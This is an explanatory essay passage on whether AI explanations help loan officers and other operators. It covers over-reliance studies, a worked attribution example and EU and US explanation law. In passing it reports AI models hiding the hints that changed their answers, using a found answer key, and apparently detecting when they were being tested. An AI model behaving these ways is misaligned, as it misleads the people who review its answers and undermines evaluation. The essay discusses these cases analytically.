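Guide Labs' tools show an operator which named concepts raised the model's score for a word. A loan officer whose system has just rejected Ana needs different information, because he has to decide whether to overrule the system, tell Ana why she was refused, and record enough for someone to review the decision later.

Suppose the lender's model has a neuron that reliably fires when a file mentions late payments. The officer learns that the model registered the mention, which he can already see in the file. He doesn't learn whether the late payments really happened or whether the mention lowered the score. A feature can have the right label and no effect, like the second "green" feature in Anthropic's test about the color of grass.

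To make the neuron useful to him, someone would have to measure its effect on the score, decide how large an effect deserves a warning, and put the result into words for Ana. They would also have to save the result with the model version that produced it, because a retrained model may refuse her for different reasons. This is all design work, so even if a model's neurons were perfectly readable, operators would not get explanations by default.

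### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Researchers rarely test explanations on people. Under 1 per cent of explainable-AI papers include such tests, according to the title of a paper cited in *Raising the Stakes* (2025). The best-known experiments are several years old, and their results were discouraging.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw a "clear" model that showed its weights, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment. Every version gave the same predictions for the test apartments, so any difference in people's behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

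In the first experiment, 1,250 people were each assigned to one of these four versions or to a group with no model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve apartments, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The first ten apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

People who saw the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than other participants did, and people who saw a clear model were less likely to correct the two bad predictions. The later experiments were designed to find out why.

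| Experiment | What changed | Correcting the model's large mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York prices | Clear model did worse |
| 2 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Clear model did worse again |
| 3 | People made an estimate before seeing the model | People with a clear model did better than in experiments 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Some people saw a note pointing out the odd apartments | With the note, the difference essentially disappeared |

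The most likely explanation is that people overlooked the extra bathrooms because they were busy reading the weights. The clear eight-feature model, which showed the most information, had the worst results on several measures.

A linear model with two features is about as readable as a model can be, so these results count against the idea that readability alone improves decisions. They count less against Caruana's pneumonia model, whose readability helped because specialists studied its curves before anyone used it on patients. The specialists had time to ask why asthma seemed to protect people, while an operator working through a queue of cases does not.

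### Agreeing more often, right or wrong

Earlier studies seemed more encouraging, because people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these studies the AI alone would have made better decisions than people did with its help.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
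| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing someone's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition in food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

On loan defaults, people helped by an AI closed only about 68 per cent of the performance gap between unaided people and the AI. When the AI is this much better than people, anything that makes them agree with it will improve their results, whether or not they understand the AI.

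Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Each of their 1,626 participants judged whether beer reviews were favorable, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in the reviews or gave written reasons for an answer to the logic question.

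On all three tasks, people working with the AI beat both the AI and people working alone. Explanations added no significant improvement over the confidence score. They made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that the AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly:

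| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 76 | 8 | 76 + 12 = 88 |
| With explanation | 79 | 11 | 79 + 9 = 88 |

The total is the same, but people now accept 55 per cent of the wrong answers instead of 40, which researchers call over-reliance. This matters whenever accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice, as it might if a loan officer is the last person who could catch an unfair refusal.

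Some of the explanations in this study came from human experts, so poor machine-written explanations can't be the only cause of the result. The result is relevant to language models, which can now justify almost any answer in fluent prose, but applying it to them is an extrapolation. The participants were crowd workers on tasks that needed little training, and a clinician or an experienced underwriter may notice errors that crowd workers would miss.

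### When checking is worth the effort

Later experiments found conditions in which explanations do help. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people over-rely on AI as a choice, after weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simplified form, a person will check the advice if

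chance that it is wrong × cost of accepting wrong advice > cost of checking

They tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance, meaning how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. On harder mazes, where solving the maze alone took much more work than checking the explanation, explanations reduced it. Over-reliance fell further when the explanations were easier to check, and it also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

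This accounts for some of the earlier failures. Reading an AI's argument about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so the explanation saves no effort. The formula also implies that people will check less as models improve. Suppose a wrong loan decision costs $2,000 and checking costs $40 of an officer's time. If the system is wrong one time in 20, each check prevents an average loss of $100, more than it costs. If the system is wrong one time in 100, each check prevents an average loss of only $20, and the officer will rationally stop checking unless a better explanation brings the cost below that. He may stop sooner if Ana bears the cost of the mistake instead of him.

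However, a maze is a favorable case because anyone can follow a path and see whether it reaches the exit. Programmers can likewise run a test, and lawyers can look up a cited case. An explanation of Ana's score can help a loan officer check the facts and the reasoning, but it can't show him whether she would have repaid. I therefore expect the maze results to apply to work whose answers are easy to verify, and much less to predictions about people.

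### How much to show, and to whom

An interface can also make operators slow down, for example by making them wait before the explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of such measures, which are called "cognitive forcing". People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. They did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a lender that chooses an interface by asking its officers which they prefer may well choose a worse one.

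Designers face a similar conflict over how much detail to give. "Each late payment lowered your score by 65 points" takes seconds to read but is wrong for Ben. An explanation that is true for both Ana and Ben has to describe when neuron 1 switches on. Ana's letter should give the short version, and an auditor's file should give the long one. It is harder to decide what the officer's screen should show, because the apartment experiments suggest that extra detail there can distract him from an obvious oddity in the file.

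A plain confidence score is quicker still. If it is well calibrated, answers marked 60 per cent are wrong four times in ten, and the officer knows where to spend his time. But the score gives him nothing to tell Ana, and it can mislead, as when Claude Mythos Preview gave a correct answer with low confidence after finding an answer key. Bansal and colleagues combined confidence with explanations in a system that explained only its own answer when it was confident, and also explained the alternative when it wasn't. This didn't significantly improve decisions, though there were hints that it moved people's agreement with the AI in the right direction.

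The riskiest way to judge explanations is by whether operators accept them. Explanations can make operators more likely to accept wrong answers, so a developer who optimizes for acceptance may get explanations that are more persuasive but no more faithful.

### Ana's refusal, explained three ways

Suppose first that the lender uses the hidden-layer credit model with a SHAP-type attribution. The method has to compare Ana with someone, here a typical applicant who scores 650.

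| Factor | Typical applicant | Ana | Points attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of accounts | 8 years | 5 years | −67.5 |
| Debt ratio | 30% | 50% | −45 |
| Late payments | 0 | 2 | −67.5 |
| Score | 650 | 470 | −180 |

The method turns the typical applicant into Ana one factor at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects. Adding the late payments first lowers the score by 5 points, adding them last lowers it by 130, and the average over all six orders is 67.5. The officer can check each listed fact against Ana's file. But if he reads the table as a forecast, he will tell her that a clean payment record would have brought her to 537.5, when the model would have given her 600. The attributions also depend on whom Ana is compared with. If the lender had compared her with Ben, who also has two late payments, the method would have attributed nothing to the late payments.

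Now suppose that the lender's model calculates its score from named concepts, plus one part with no name. From a starting score of 600, it takes off 60 points for repayment trouble, 30 for a short credit history and 40 for the unnamed part, which again makes 470. If Ana shows that the late payments were her bank's mistake, the officer can set "repayment trouble" to zero, and her score rises to 530. He should still correct the file and run the model again, in case the late payments also affected the other parts. Without the unnamed part, Ana would have scored 510 and been accepted, but the officer can't tell her what that part represents.

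In the third version, a language model reads the file and writes that Ana has paid late twice and already has a debt ratio of 50 per cent, so another loan would strain her finances. This version is the easiest to read and send. The officer can check both facts and judge whether the argument fits the lender's policy, but he can't tell from the explanation whether these reasons produced the model's answer. If her postcode influenced the answer, the explanation might well omit it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually omitted the hints that had changed its answers.

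| Account | Are the facts right? | What would have changed the result? | Did something improper count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Can check each factor | Needs a rerun | Shows only the listed factors, and one may stand in for another |
| Named concepts | Must go back to the file | Shown for each concept, with the rest held fixed | May be hidden in another concept or the unnamed part |
| Written rationale | Can check the facts it mentions | Needs a rerun | May be left out |

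Changing the file and running the model again helps with all three. A language model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so he would need to run each version several times.

### What lenders have to explain

European law gives Ana a limited right to an explanation. Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, someone seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The organization using the system must provide them. A lender could probably comply by telling Ana her score, the threshold, what the officer did and which factors mattered most, since the article doesn't require an account of the model's neurons.

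Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires them to design these systems so that people can oversee and override them, and to help people stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The experiments suggest that these aims can conflict, because information added for transparency may make people worse at noticing errors.

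The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed both articles in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the changes as targeted and the Act's core obligations as unchanged.

| Article | Applies from |
|---|---|
| 13 and 14, for listed uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
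| 86 | 2 August 2026, on a plain reading |

It is arguable when Article 86 takes effect. The amendment leaves its date unchanged but postpones the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A lender could also cite the exemption for high-risk systems already in use before their rules take effect, which lasts until someone significantly changes the design. Ana has a firmer claim under the EU's data protection law, which the Court of Justice applied in its ruling on the Austrian phone contract.

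American law requires less detail but has applied to credit for much longer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must disclose its principal reasons for a refusal. The official interpretation published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that the reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just tell Ana that she failed to reach a qualifying score. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, and may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

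A lender could write such a letter from any of the three accounts of Ana's refusal, but it is hard to make sure that the reasons in it are the real ones. In 2022 the CFPB stated that lenders couldn't use the excuse that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), the CFPB told lenders not to pick reasons from a sample checklist when none of them accurately describes the case.

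The agency withdrew both documents, along with dozens of others, in May 2025 through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The documents interpreted the law, so the duty to give specific reasons remains, but the agency also announced in the notice that it would enforce less. The agency amended Regulation B in 2026, and Goodwin Procter's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) doesn't list the duty to give reasons among the subjects of the amendments.

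### Can testing replace explanation?

If explanations often fail to improve decisions, a lender might do better to spend money on testing instead. Doctors prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands because trials show that they work. A lender could likewise measure how often its system is wrong, compare results across groups of applicants, watch for changes over time, and send uncertain cases to a loan officer. None of this requires understanding the model, so it would work just as well if large models always remained opaque.

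This is a good argument about whether to use a system at all, but test data can contain the same misleading patterns that the model learned. Caruana's pneumonia model would have scored well on held-out records from the same hospitals, because they contained the same misleading pattern about asthma. A trial that followed the model's advice might have revealed the problem that was found by reading the curves, but it would have put patients with asthma at risk.

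Lenders have a related problem, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. If the system wrongly turns down people like Ana, monitoring the loans it approved won't reveal the error. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and track whether they repay, though it would lose money on some of them.

Ruling out rare failures by testing takes many tests. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Those tests also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model can't detect the difference, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently could.

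Testing also can't produce the reasons that Ana is owed, except in a limited way, by rerunning her case with one fact changed. But it is a good way to find out whether explanations are worth showing to officers. A lender could plant some wrong recommendations among old files whose outcomes it knows, then give some officers explanations and others only a confidence score. It could then count how many of the planted errors each group catches and how much good advice each group rejects.
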